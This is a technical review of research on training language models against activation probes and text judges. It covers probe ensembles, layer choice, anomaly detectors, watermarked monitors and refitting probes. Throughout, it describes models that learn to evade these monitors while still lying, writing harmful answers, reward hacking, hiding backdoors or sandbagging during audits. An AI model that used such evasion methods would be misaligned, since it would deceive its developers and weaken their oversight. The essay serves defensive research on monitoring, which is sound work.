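Before any of these studies, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) used a linear probe as part of a reward in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They used the probe to find signs of sycophancy inside a reward model, the separate network that scores responses, and subtracted a penalty for them from the reward. Optimising for this reward made several open models less sycophantic. Because the probe read the reward model, the policy could influence the probe's score only through the text.

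Cundy and Gleave asked when such training produces honesty and when it produces better liars. Their simulated labeller valued an undetected lie at 2 points, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1, so with a lie detector of recall $R$ an average lie is worth

$$2(1-R) - R = 2 - 3R$$

which is less than the truth as soon as $R$ exceeds one third. By this rough calculation even a mediocre detector should make honesty the better choice.

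The calculation fails if the policy can find lies that the detector catches less often than average. When Cundy and Gleave trained with GRPO, which keeps sampling new responses, some policies evaded the detector and lied more than 85% of the time. GRPO produced honest policies when the detector's recall was high enough or when a strong KL penalty kept the policy close to the original model. The KL penalty plausibly helps because the detector is more likely to miss unusual lies, which are also the furthest from how the original model writes.

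They also tried Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of labelled response pairs. With DPO, the rate of lying stayed below 25% at realistic levels of detector recall. Because DPO never samples from the policy during training, there is little opportunity for it to find responses that the detector misses. It also can't find better honest answers than those in the data, so it doesn't replace reinforcement learning where a developer needs exploration.

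These results make the coding environment look like a hard case in every respect. It used GRPO, the recall was 0.51, and the KL coefficient was 0.001, compared with 0.05 and 0.1 in Wolf and colleagues' programming and mathematics runs. The coefficients aren't strictly comparable between such different set-ups, and nobody has tested whether a stronger KL penalty would have kept the coding policies honest or how much it would have slowed learning of the task.

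### Whether to train on probes at all

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) that developers should train a model on its outputs and never on the tools that people use to inspect how it arrives at them. He argued that training on those tools teaches the model to defeat them, and developers then lose the means to detect problems. The loss is hard to notice because a broken probe flags nothing, just as a working probe flags nothing when the model behaves well. The run in which recall fell from 89% to 48% without a single hack fits this argument closely.

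Nanda, who regards the choice between probes and outputs as an empirical question, is one of the three researchers behind that finding. The experiments lend some support to his case for research. Judges that read only the text failed in the coding environment too, so restricting training to outputs wouldn't have avoided the problem. Screening with a weak probe removed the sycophancy that training would otherwise have taught, and caused no drift in the coding tests. But Wong and colleagues report that none of their interventions fully prevented reward hacking without reducing performance, so a developer has to weigh a partial benefit against possible damage to the monitor.

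Much of the disagreement may depend on what a given probe has learned to detect. If a lie detector responds to lying itself, the easiest way for the policy to satisfy it is to tell the truth, but if it responds to features that merely tend to accompany lies, the policy can drop those features and keep lying. Most probes probably do some of both. Cundy and Gleave examined their own detector on one example and found that it depended strongly on whether the answer was true, but also partly on spurious correlations. They could edit a response by hand so that it misled the detector while keeping its meaning. On this view, a general rule for or against training on probes makes little sense, because the risk differs from probe to probe. However, developers can't tell from high test accuracy which kind of probe they have, and even the probe fitted on the coding hack drifted on new seeds.

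A compromise is to train on some probes and keep others for auditing. Goodfire sees its result as encouraging for this plan, since probes fitted before training remained valid afterwards. However, the held-out probes are informative only if they don't share the weaknesses of the probes in the reward, and several of Gupta and Jenner's held-out probes did. Wong and colleagues also saw shared weaknesses among language-model judges. When the judge in the reward lost 43% of its accuracy, three judges not used in training lost between 30% and 34%.

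A held-out probe also stops being an independent check if a team keeps retraining its model until the probe no longer flags it. When the probe does flag something, the team would learn more by investigating what the model was doing before retraining it. Testing the probe on stored examples would also help the team judge whether it can rely on an absence of flags.

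## Ensembles and probes on several layers

A developer can also run several probes and combine their outputs. The policy may then have to get a response past all of them to avoid a flag. The added difficulty depends on whether the probes miss different responses. Probes fitted on the same examples at the same layer tend to miss the same ones, and in Gupta and Jenner's test an ensemble of 128 probes did hardly better than an ensemble of 16.

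### Three ways to combine verdicts

Let $S_1, \dots, S_P$ be the scores that $P$ probes give one response after pooling over its tokens. The ensemble can flag the response under one of three conditions:

$$\text{average: } \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} S_p > \tau \qquad \text{worst case: } \max_p S_p > \tau \qquad \text{any alarm: } S_p > \tau_p \text{ for some } p$$

If all members share a threshold, the worst-case and any-alarm rules are the same. Separate thresholds help when the scores are on different scales, as they may be for probes on different layers.

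An average over probes has much the same weakness as an average over tokens. Suppose five probes each score a bad response 0.75, and the threshold is 0.5. If the policy lowers two of the scores to 0.05, the average falls to 0.47 and the response passes, although three probes still score it 0.75. Under the other two rules, the ensemble still flags it.

Averaging over probes, like averaging over tokens, rewards partial progress, so the policy can learn to evade the probes one at a time. If any alarm brings a fixed penalty, GRPO gets a learning signal only when a response evades all five probes.

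For linear probes on the same layer, averaging can even turn the whole ensemble into one probe. If the developer averages the weighted sums before applying the sigmoid, then

$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} (w_p \cdot x + b_p) = \bar{w} \cdot x + \bar{b}$$

where $\bar{w}$ and $\bar{b}$ are the average weights and constant. The averaged direction may be less noisy than any single one, but the policy has only that one direction to evade.

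### False alarms and shared misses

The any-alarm rule is the hardest to evade, but it combines all the probes' false alarms. If each probe has a false positive rate of 1% and misses 10% of bad responses, and their errors are independent, an ensemble of $P$ probes has a false positive rate of $1 - 0.99^P$ and misses a fraction $0.1^P$ of bad responses.

Now suppose that half of each probe's errors are shared by all the probes and the rest are independent. Then 0.5% of good responses set off every probe, and 5% of bad responses get past every probe.

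| Probes | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, half shared | Misses, independent errors | Misses, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 2.5% | 0.01% | 5.0% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 8.2% | practically 0 | 5.0% |

When the probes share errors, the ensemble raises fewer false alarms than it would if their errors were independent, but it also loses most of its benefit. Adding more probes never brings the miss rate below 5%, and false alarms keep increasing.

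Shared misses matter more under reinforcement learning, because training reinforces the responses that go unflagged. With one probe, 57% of groups of eight bad responses contain at least one miss. With four independent probes, only 0.08% of groups contain a response that all four miss, so training would rarely include an example of successful evasion. If half of the errors are shared, the figure is still 34%.

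A developer can keep the ensemble's total false positive rate at 1% by raising each probe's threshold. With 16 independent probes, each would need a false positive rate of about 0.063%, or one false alarm in 1,600 good responses. The test sets described above usually contain a few hundred good responses, far too few to set such a threshold. Higher thresholds also reduce each probe's recall, which removes some of the ensemble's advantage.

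With an ensemble of weak probes, hacking may still earn more reward than honest attempts. Four hypothetical probes with independent errors, each as good as the deception probe in the coding environment (recall 0.51, false positive rate 9.6%), would together catch 94% of hacks but wrongly flag 33% of good responses. With the same rewards and penalty as before, the average reward would be 0.67 for a hack and 0.55 for an honest attempt.

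Real monitors are often far from independent. When a policy learned to get past one language-model judge, the judges it had never trained against lost accuracy too. But Wong and colleagues also found nearly opposite weaknesses in two versions of a judge, the language model GLM 5.1 with and without written reasoning. The version with reasoning was inaccurate on hacks that had no explanation outside the code, while the other tended to be more accurate on such hacks. A policy might find it hard to get past both versions at once, but Wong and colleagues used them in separate runs. They advise developers to select judges for robustness and uncorrelated errors as well as accuracy.

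### An ensemble of similar probes

Gupta and Jenner tried to build a varied ensemble by penalising linear probes for pointing in similar directions. They fitted ensembles of 16, 64 and 128 probes on Llama 3 8B, using 300 harmful and harmless responses and the loss

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + 0.1 \cdot \frac{1}{P(P-1)} \sum_{j \neq k} \left|\cos(w_j, w_k)\right|$$

The first term is the average cross-entropy of the probes. The second penalizes the cosine similarity between their weight vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

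They then measured recall at a 0.5% false positive rate on the original model and on one trained by reinforcement learning to evade a mean-pooled linear probe.

| Probes in the ensemble | Recall on the original model | Recall on the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 64 | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| 128 | 0.89 | 0.42 |

All three ensembles lost more than half of their recall. The rise from 0.38 to 0.42 is within the margin of error for 300 test responses. Gupta and Jenner conclude that fitting many probes for harmfulness does not capture what the policy has learned.

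These ensembles failed even though the policy had been trained against a single probe and never against any of them. That is a worse result for linear ensembles than failure under direct training would have been, but the test doesn't show how using an ensemble in the reward would change what the policy learns. Gupta and Jenner also compared the ensembles only with one another, so it is unclear whether 16 probes did any better on this policy than one would have.

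The ensemble probably failed because its probes were too similar. Their pairwise cosine similarities stayed between 0.6 and 0.7, whereas two random directions in Llama 3's 4,096-dimensional activations typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero. Making the probes orthogonal would have reduced the similarity penalty in the loss by only 0.06 to 0.07, so training kept similar directions wherever different ones would have raised the cross-entropy by more than that. A heavier penalty might have made the probes more varied, though probably less accurate.

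A short calculation shows how little such an ensemble adds. Take $P$ weight vectors of length 1 and let every pair have cosine similarity $c$. The smallest change in an activation that lowers all $P$ weighted sums by a given amount is larger than the change needed for a single probe by the factor

$$\sqrt{\frac{P}{1+(P-1)\,c}}$$

With $c = 0.65$, the factor is 1.22 for 16 probes and 1.24 for 128. A single shift of the activations, about a quarter larger than the shift that defeats one probe, therefore defeats all 128, and increasing the number of probes from 16 to 128 makes almost no difference. If the probes were orthogonal, the factor would be 4 for 16 probes and 11.3 for 128.

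Orthogonal directions alone would not be enough, though. The probes were all token-level and linear, on a single model, and most of the evasion that Gupta and Jenner analysed came from changes in the text. If formatting tokens score as harmless in every probe's direction, they lower every probe's mean. An ensemble of one mean-pooled and one max-pooled probe would probably have done better than 128 mean-pooled ones, because the policies that learned to evade mean pooling did not evade max pooling.

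### Which layers to probe

Another way to vary the members is to put them on different layers. Gupta and Jenner trained separate policies against linear probes on five layers of Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. Each policy made three passes through the prompts with a fixed probe threshold. The table gives the best of four reward weightings for each layer. (The paper's text once names Llama 2 7B as the model, but the table and the rest of the description name Llama 3 8B.)

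| Measure | Layer 4 | Layer 10 | Layer 18 | Layer 24 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion rate at 1% FPR | 0.897 | 0.31 | 0.256 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| StrongREJECT score | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

The policies almost completely evaded the probes near the beginning and end of the network while still writing harmful answers. They evaded the probe on each of the three middle layers for only a quarter to a third of responses. The differences among those three layers are too small to show which is best.

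Gupta and Jenner suggest that early and late layers mostly represent simple things, such as which token the model is reading or which should come next. A probe on these layers would then depend heavily on particular words, and a policy can change its words without changing the answer's meaning. The trained Llama 2 policy's responses fit this explanation, since they noticeably lowered recall only at Qwen's early layers. However, Gupta and Jenner don't report how often responses evaded these five probes before training. If the probes at layers 4 and 30 were already missing many responses, the policy had less to learn.

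Probes on different layers do not fail independently either. When Gupta and Jenner trained Llama 2 against a probe on layer 10, the recall of probes on other layers also fell, although the policy was not rewarded for evading them. This is unsurprising, because all the layers process the same text, and the text had changed. Changes to the activations at layer 10 also carry over to layer 11 unless the next computation cancels them.

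These results favour placing a single probe in the middle of the network and leaving the first and last few layers out of an ensemble. Under the average rule, a policy could lower the average score by evading the members that are easiest to evade. Under the any-alarm rule, those members would do less damage, but they would add false alarms and soon stop catching anything. Probes on two or three middle layers should give some extra protection, though less than independent probes would.

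More generally, combining probes on four or eight layers, or using attention probes, can reduce evasion without ending it.

*Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage and deception, uses linear and MLP ensembles on a wider spread of six layers, at 30%, 42%, 55%, 67%, 80% and 90% of the model's depth. It fits each layer's probe independently, after dividing the activations by their typical length at that layer. This puts the layers on a similar scale, which matters for any rule that compares or averages their scores. In a model with 32 layers, the six probes would be on layers 10, 13, 18, 21, 26 and 29. Most of these are in the range where Gupta and Jenner's policies struggled to evade probes, but the last is next to layer 30, where evasion was nearly complete.

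### Detectors of different kinds

Ensemble members that work in different ways should share fewer blind spots. In *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation*, Chaudhary and Barez (2025) built SafetyNet, an ensemble of four anomaly detectors that raises an alarm if any one of them does. Anomaly detectors are trained only on harmless data and flag whatever deviates from it, so they need no examples of the bad behaviour.

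One of the four uses principal component analysis (PCA), which describes the harmless data by the few directions in which they vary most. Two others are autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and reconstruct it, and do so badly when the input is unfamiliar. The fourth is the Mahalanobis distance

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the harmless data and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. A deviation counts for more in a direction in which harmless data rarely vary.

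Chaudhary and Barez tested SafetyNet on five backdoored models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which behave harmfully when the prompt contains a trigger. They then fine-tuned the models to make their internal attention patterns on triggered prompts resemble those on ordinary ones. This was supervised training with gradients, not reinforcement learning. SafetyNet's accuracy fell from between 97% and 100% to an average of 89.8%, while its AUROC stayed at 100%.

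The Llama 3 results are the best argument for mixing detectors. The fine-tuning made the patterns harder for one kind of detector to recognise, but it raised the share of triggered prompts that the PCA detector caught from 34% to 100%. Chaudhary and Barez report no attack in their main tests that defeated all four detectors at once.

Other results in the paper make the near-perfect result doubtful. Llama 3's accuracy after fine-tuning is 69.1% in the main results, but the ensemble scores 100% under every attack in a separate comparison of the detectors. In the appendix, the ensemble's AUROC on Llama 2 and Llama 3 is only 0.66 to 0.78, and the Mahalanobis detector alone scores higher in ten of twelve comparisons. When the detectors read activations instead of attention patterns, the Mahalanobis detector catches every triggered prompt by itself, so the other three can add only false alarms.

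Chaudhary and Barez acknowledge that the any-alarm rule increases false positives, and their thresholds allow a rough estimate of how many. On the main dataset, each detector fires at two standard deviations above the mean for harmless data. If the scores follow a normal distribution, each detector has a false positive rate of 2.3%, and four independent detectors have a combined rate of 8.8%. On a second backdoor dataset, they lowered the threshold to half a standard deviation. Under the same assumptions, each detector would flag 31% of harmless prompts, and the four together would flag 77%. The detection rates of about 80% that they report for that dataset mean little without the matching false positive rates.

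Gupta and Jenner's Mahalanobis detector could not reliably detect the trained policy, but this result conflicts with SafetyNet's less than it seems to. On known jailbreaks, their detector caught most responses at a 5% false positive rate and almost none at 1%. SafetyNet's thresholds are closer to the 5% setting, where such detectors do well.

The tasks also differ. A backdoor trigger can produce an internal pattern that ordinary prompts lack. Gupta and Jenner had removed their models' refusals before fitting the detector, and they suspect that harmful answers were then no longer unusual enough to detect. An anomaly detector might therefore work well as the member of an ensemble that differs from the rest when the developer can tolerate several false alarms per hundred responses, but there is little sign that it would help at a false alarm rate of 1%.

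### A monitor with a secret key

Anyone who fits a probe on the same data finds much the same direction, so a second probe fitted this way does not give a developer an independent monitor. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, instead use a secret key to choose a random direction for each monitored layer. They then fine-tune the model so that its activations move towards these directions in harmful responses and away from them in harmless ones. Another term in the loss keeps the model's output close to what it was before fine-tuning. The monitor averages the cosine similarity between the activations and the secret directions over the response, with more weight on later tokens.

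The monitor was tested on Qwen2.5-7B against attackers who rewrite prompts to get harmful answers, not against a policy in training. The attackers know the whole method except the key. They can build a stand-in monitor with their own key, but they cannot query the real one. The table shows the share of harmful responses that each monitor missed at a 1% false positive rate when AutoDAN searched for the prompts.

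| Monitor | Search ignored the monitor | Search also tried to evade a stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (reads text) | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (reads text) | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Activation probe | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Activation watermarking | 0.68 | 0.37 |

In the row for the activation probe, prompts that evaded one probe also evaded a second, independently fitted probe 93% of the time, so a second fit adds little protection. With different secret keys, the rate averaged 37% and ranged from 24% to 59% for individual pairs.

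The search that ignored the watermark got past the monitor 68% of the time. Aremu and colleagues emphasise the 37% rate for the less successful method, but an attacker has no reason to choose that one. The 68% is still the lowest rate in its column, but by a much smaller margin. The monitor also takes a weighted average over tokens, so dilution may weaken it, but these tests did not examine that separately.

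Aremu and colleagues searched for prompts that produced harmful answers and evaded four monitors at once, each with a different key. Of 1,000 candidates, 16 (1.6%) did, close to the 1.9% ($0.37^4$) expected if each monitor independently missed 37%. Six of the 16 (37.5%) also evaded a fifth monitor. If the monitors mostly missed the same prompts, nearly all 16 should have evaded it. The sample is small (the 95% confidence interval for the fifth monitor's miss rate is 18% to 61%), but random keys seem to bring monitors closer to independence than refitting does.

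This protection may not survive reinforcement learning. If the reward includes the monitor's output, the policy can test the secret key with every response, and Aremu and colleagues make no claims about attackers who can query the monitor. To keep the key secret, a developer would have to leave the monitor out of the reward. Even then, ordinary training could weaken the watermark, because it exists only in the weights that training changes. Installing the watermark also changed scores on seven benchmarks by between +0.1 and −2.2 percentage points, with the largest loss on a programming test.

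### Ensembles inside the reward

There is little evidence about policies trained against an ensemble. Wolf and colleagues come closest. They set the reward to the lower of two probes' scores, both read from a frozen copy. The lower score is the worst case because a high score means a good puzzle. For the 7-billion-parameter solver, taking the lower score reduced the share of puzzles on the most common topic from 67% to 54%, but the share of useful puzzles was 9.8%, compared with 12.6% with one probe and 5.3% before training.

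That result suggests that a second probe can limit how much a policy exploits the first probe's quirks, though the policy does somewhat worse at the task. It doesn't show whether a policy would keep misbehaving and learn to evade both probes, because they were used to recognise useful puzzles. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) also trained with several probes and got its best results by using them in turn, but it used supervised fine-tuning with gradients through the probes.

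No published work seems to have trained a policy with GRPO against an ensemble of misbehaviour probes. Such a test would need to compare the ensemble with a single probe at the same overall false positive rate. Otherwise, an ensemble that flags a response when any of its probes fires could look more robust merely because it flags more responses, including harmless ones.

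## Refitting probes after the model has changed

The probes in an ensemble are usually all fitted before reinforcement learning. A developer can also fit a new probe afterwards, on the changed model's activations. Whether this helps depends mostly on which responses the developer uses to fit it.

Papers use "retraining" for three practices. In the first, the developer refits the probe once on ordinary data, meaning harmful and harmless responses collected from the changed model without looking for evasion. In adversarial retraining, the developer adds known examples of evasion to the fitting data. In repeated refitting, the developer keeps updating the probe while the model is still training, and each new version supplies the next part of the training signal.

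### A new probe on ordinary data

Gupta and Jenner tested refitting on ordinary data with a policy that learned to evade detection only when the prompt contained a trigger, a fixed marker string. They trained Llama 2 7B on 800 harmful prompts with the trigger and 200 without it. On prompts with the trigger, the reward favoured harmful answers that a mean-pooled linear probe missed. On prompts without it, they reversed the sign of the probe term, so the policy received more reward when the probe flagged its harmful answer.

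The trained model simulates one that is easy to monitor with probes during an audit but hard to monitor in use. Gupta and Jenner then fitted a new probe of the same type on the trained model's activations, using only responses to prompts without the trigger. They tested the old and new probes on 300 harmless responses, 300 harmful responses to prompts without the trigger, and 300 harmful responses to prompts with it.

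Recall at a 1% false positive rate mostly stayed above 95% on harmful responses without the trigger. On triggered responses, it fell steadily for both the old and new probes as training continued against stricter thresholds. The new probe did somewhat better but still missed much of the triggered behaviour.

Gupta and Jenner also measured the Wasserstein distance between the scores of harmful and harmless responses, which is the average distance that scores have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For triggered responses, this distance shrank for both the old and new probes, and models that were harder for the old probe were also harder for the new one. If training had only moved harmful activations away from the old probe's direction, a new fit should have found the new direction and recovered most of the lost separation.

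Harmful responses without the trigger also drifted towards the harmless ones, although training rewarded the opposite. The two groups stayed far enough apart that recall barely fell. A developer who tracks the probe scores might therefore notice a change on ordinary data that recall at a fixed false positive rate would not show.

The trigger makes this a hard test of refitting. If the policy evaded on every prompt, any ordinary sample of its harmful responses would include the evasion. The developer would still have to label those responses by reading them or with a separate judge, because the old probe would mislabel many of them as harmless. The test also covered only linear probes with mean pooling. A refitted attention or max-pooled probe might do better, but Gupta and Jenner don't report trying one in this test.

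### Adding known examples of evasion

In a preliminary follow-up, Gupta and Jenner replaced part of the new probe's fitting data with triggered responses. Recall improved and levelled off once these made up 5% of the data, which would be about 30 responses in their usual fitting set of 600. They describe this as showing some promise, though recall may have levelled off before the probe caught every triggered response.

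Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) found a similar contrast in *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone*. Refitting on clean data raised recall at a 1% false positive rate only from 0.040 to 0.146, while refitting on known evasions raised it to 0.986. They also point out that refitting on known evasions requires the defender to have already caught the evasion that the probe was supposed to find.

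How hard it is to find examples for refitting depends on where the developer looks. In a training run on harmful prompts, nearly every response is a candidate and a grader that reads the text can label thousands, so 30 examples are easy to get. In public use, if one response in 1,000 is both bad and missed by the probe, a reviewer reading at random would have to read about 30,000 responses to find 30. The search would take even longer if the bad behaviour had a rare trigger. Lies are harder still to find, because a reviewer may read one without recognising it.

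The 5% result also covers only one round. Gupta and Jenner did not train the policy again with the improved probe in the reward, so nobody knows whether the policy would have found another style the probe missed, or how many examples the next refit would have needed.

### Probes that detect fine-tuning instead of the behaviour

A refitted probe can appear to work very well for the wrong reason. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. The models failed mathematics problems they could otherwise solve, but only when told in the prompt that an audit was under way. Soopal and colleagues fitted probes to recognise these models from mean-pooled activations in five layers of Qwen 2.5-3B.

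A probe trained with negative examples from the original model perfectly separated that model from a sandbagging one. But it also flagged at least 99% of the examples from two fine-tuned models that did not sandbag. The probe had learned to detect fine-tuning, because only the positive examples came from a fine-tuned model.

The remedy is a matched control, a second model trained the same way but without the bad behaviour. Soopal and colleagues' main control used the same training prompts with every answer correct. The table shows how well this worked. A benign recipe is a way of preparing training data without sandbagging.

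| Source of the negative examples | Test | AUC | Benign examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Sandbagging model against the original, then two benign fine-tunes | 1.000 | 99.0% and 99.5% |
| Matched control | Same pair of models | 1.000 | 0% to 1.5% |
| Matched control | Same sandbagging model, a benign recipe not used in fitting | 1.000 | 25.5% |
| Matched control | Three pairs from new training runs | 0.158, 0.128 and 0.489 | Not given |
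| Matched controls from four runs | Pair from a fifth run, repeated for each of five runs | 0.762 to 1.000 | 0% to 65.5% |

Within one pair of models, the control solved the problem. On new runs, which differed only in their random seed, the same probe did no better than guessing on one pair and ranked the other two mostly the wrong way round. Pooling several runs helped, but not enough. Soopal and colleagues had decided in advance that a probe should reach an AUC of 0.9 with at most 10% false positives on four of five held-out runs. It managed one, or two when they used three benign recipes as controls. (In one of the five runs the model never learned to sandbag, so a failure there may not count against the probe. At most two of the other four passed.)

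One of the benign recipes taught the model to change its output format when the audit marker appeared, without hurting its accuracy. Soopal and colleagues tested four probes on this model, and two of them flagged its responses when the marker was present. Those two probes reacted to a change that depended on the marker, whether or not it involved sandbagging.

The same problem could have inflated Gupta and Jenner's 5% result. Their new probe avoids the simplest version of it, because its harmful and harmless examples both came from the trained model. But every prompt with the trigger was harmful, and their test data contained no harmless responses to triggered prompts. A probe fitted on data that included a few triggered responses, all labelled harmful, could have learned to recognise traces of the trigger in the activations. Adding harmless triggered responses to both the fitting and test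 data would show whether the result was inflated.

A developer who refits a probe after reinforcement learning should at least take both classes of examples from the current model. If the evading responses contain a lot of formatting, some of the harmless examples should too. A full matched control is expensive because it requires repeating the training run without whatever taught the model to misbehave. Soopal and colleagues' results suggest that a single repeat may not be enough. Their experiments used fixed probes and supervised fine-tuning of small models, so they show how refitting can mislead a developer, but not how often it does so after reinforcement learning.

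### A milder case in which nothing rewarded hiding

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* reports more encouraging results. In it, Wehner and Fritz trained Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training, on toxic comments from online discussions. Each probe applied a linear classifier to the activations at one layer, averaged over a response. After training, they compared three sets of probes: those used in training, others fitted before training but held out of it, and new ones fitted on the changed model.

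One variant used DPO, which learns from a fixed set of response pairs. The original model wrote five replies to each comment. The reply that a probe scored as least toxic became the preferred response, and the one it scored as most toxic became the rejected response. In a comparison run, a text classifier chose the pairs instead.

The other variant was supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce given texts, here the toxic comments themselves. Wehner and Fritz added the probe's estimated probability of toxicity to the loss:

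$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda\, p_{\text{probe}}$$

This sends gradients through a frozen probe. The aim was to let the model learn from toxic data without becoming as toxic as the data.

| Training | Toxic replies | AUC, probes used in training | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
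| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Before training, 22% to 23% of replies were toxic. DPO with probes cut this by more than a third. Supervised training raised toxicity, and the probe penalty prevented only a little of the increase. In every run that used probes in training, those probes could still distinguish toxic from harmless replies afterwards.

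Wehner and Fritz conclude that refitting recovers high accuracy and makes ensembles largely unnecessary where refitting is possible. The supervised run with one probe supports this, because the new probes reached 0.973, whereas the probe used in training had fallen to 0.942. The DPO runs don't show such a recovery. The new probes did slightly worse than the held-out probes fitted before training, and much worse after DPO with the text classifier. Refitting seems to have worked where accuracy had been lost, but the table contains only one clear example.

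The benefit of ensembles also depends on the training method. Using ten probes instead of one raised the AUC of held-out probes from 0.938 to 0.994 with DPO, but made a negligible difference with supervised training. These probes were more varied than Gupta and Jenner's. Each came from a different set of 500 examples, and their directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25.

None of these differences is reliable. Each condition had only one run, and Wehner and Fritz call the results noisy. They measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the gap between 38% and 35% is three replies. After DPO, only 11 to 15 of the 100 replies were still toxic, and an AUC computed from so few positives can move by several hundredths by chance.

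A probe can also keep a fairly high AUC and still miss most bad responses at the low false positive rates used elsewhere. If the scores of toxic and harmless replies were normally distributed with the same spread, an AUC of 0.926 would correspond to a recall of only 39% at 1% FPR, and 0.992 to a recall of 86%. A drop in recall is easier to fix when the probe still ranks replies well. Wehner and Fritz suspect that supervised training lowered all the scores without changing their order much, in which case the developer only needs to lower the threshold.

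The outcome was probably milder mainly because of what the training rewarded. The DPO runs were meant to reduce toxicity, and a less toxic reply lowered the probe's toxicity score without evasion. They didn't reward the model for staying toxic while looking harmless, as Gupta and Jenner's training did. The supervised runs did push the model to reproduce toxic text, which may be why the probes used in training lost a little accuracy there.

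DPO also gave the model no chance to try out ways to evade the probe, because the probe scored all the pairs before training started and its scores didn't respond to any later changes in the activations. Wehner and Fritz offer a different explanation, that learning to tell preferred from rejected replies encourages the model to keep the features that the probe reads. Their data can't distinguish between the two explanations. Ordinary training can also make a probe go out of date. In the run with the text classifier, held-out probes lost accuracy although no probe was used in training, and refitting didn't restore it.

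### Refitting while training continues

Refitting a probe once, after training, is too late to influence what the model learned. Repeated refitting is meant to keep the probe accurate as the model changes during training. Nanda worries more about repeated refitting than about training on a fixed probe. If training defeats a fixed probe, he expects that a developer can probably fit another one afterwards. But if the developer refits every 100 steps, for example, each new probe removes one way for the model to evade detection, and training may end up favouring a model whose representations no probe of that kind can read. He concedes that regular refitting would probably make the training more effective, and that his worry is an intuition that experiments would need to test.

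A commenter objected that the risk seems the same in each round: if a refitted linear probe could still follow one shift in the model's activations, there is no obvious reason to expect the next shift to be different. Nanda answered that repeated rounds put much more pressure on the model to become unreadable altogether. Who is right depends on whether training can remove every readable trace of a behaviour more easily than it can remove the behaviour itself.

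The most direct evidence comes from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by a group from Zurich and Tübingen. The group used probes as the only signal for improving behaviour and compared fixed probes with ones updated after every training step. To reduce harmfulness, they trained a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed, and Mistral 7B, which had never learned to refuse. To increase honesty, they trained Qwen3-14B.

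At each step, the model wrote responses to harmful and harmless prompts, and the probe computed the weighted sum $z_t$ for each token, with positive values indicating harm. For a single probe, the loss was

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \max(0,\; 1 + z_t)$$

A token with $z_t = 2$ adds 3 to the sum, one with $z_t = -0.5$ adds 0.5, and any token with $z_t$ below −1 adds nothing. An extremely harmless token therefore can't cancel out a harmful one, as it could if the loss averaged the weighted sums directly. A second term penalised changes to the model's output on ordinary instructions. Gradients passed through the probe into the model, so the training was not reinforcement learning.

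After each step, the updated probes were trained further on the same labelled examples, using new activations from the current model. For harmfulness, the examples were 750 harmful and 750 harmless completions. Since the texts stayed the same, the updates needed no new labelling.

The models quickly learned to evade the fixed probes. Their activations moved to the harmless side of the probes' decision boundary while the harmful behaviour continued, and the StrongREJECT score levelled off at a high value. With updated probes, the score fell substantially, and general abilities stayed roughly constant. The honesty training also reduced how often the model's answers under pressure contradicted its stated beliefs.

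For the probes tested, updating mattered far more than design. A single linear probe and a set of 16 non-linear probes, any of which could flag a token, gave similar results when both were fixed and when both were updated. This fits the disappointing results for ensembles of similar probes. The model could still evade 16 fixed probes, but a single updated probe was harder to evade because it kept changing.

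Oddly, the changed models rarely refused harmful requests and instead often reinterpreted them as harmless ones. One model answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for fajitas, explaining that a "bomb" is a very tasty dish. Such an answer is safe, but a developer might prefer an honest refusal.

After training, the group fitted new linear probes, which detected harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as probes on the original models. This is evidence against Nanda's worry from a setting where it should have been more likely to come true, because he is more concerned about training with gradients through a probe than about using a probe in the reward.

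The result doesn't rule out Nanda's claim, which is about what happens eventually. The group analysed checkpoints chosen to retain at least 95% of the original model's general abilities, and a longer run or a weaker penalty for changing the model might make the activations harder for probes to read. A model can also represent harmfulness clearly across a labelled dataset and still produce a few harmful responses that a newly trained probe misses, as Gupta and Jenner's triggered model did. An audit would have to test the probe on those responses.

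It is also uncertain how much of the benefit would carry over to reinforcement learning. A model trained with gradients through the probe can lower its scores by shifting its activations, and running old texts through the current model will reveal the shift if it affects those texts too. A policy trained by reinforcement learning relies more on changing what it writes. In Gupta and Jenner's swap test, changed text accounted for about 70% of the lost recall. Old texts contain no examples of the new style, so a developer would need freshly labelled responses from the policy for each refit. If a reliable judge has to label them anyway, it may be simpler to put the judge in the reward, unless it is too expensive to run on every response.

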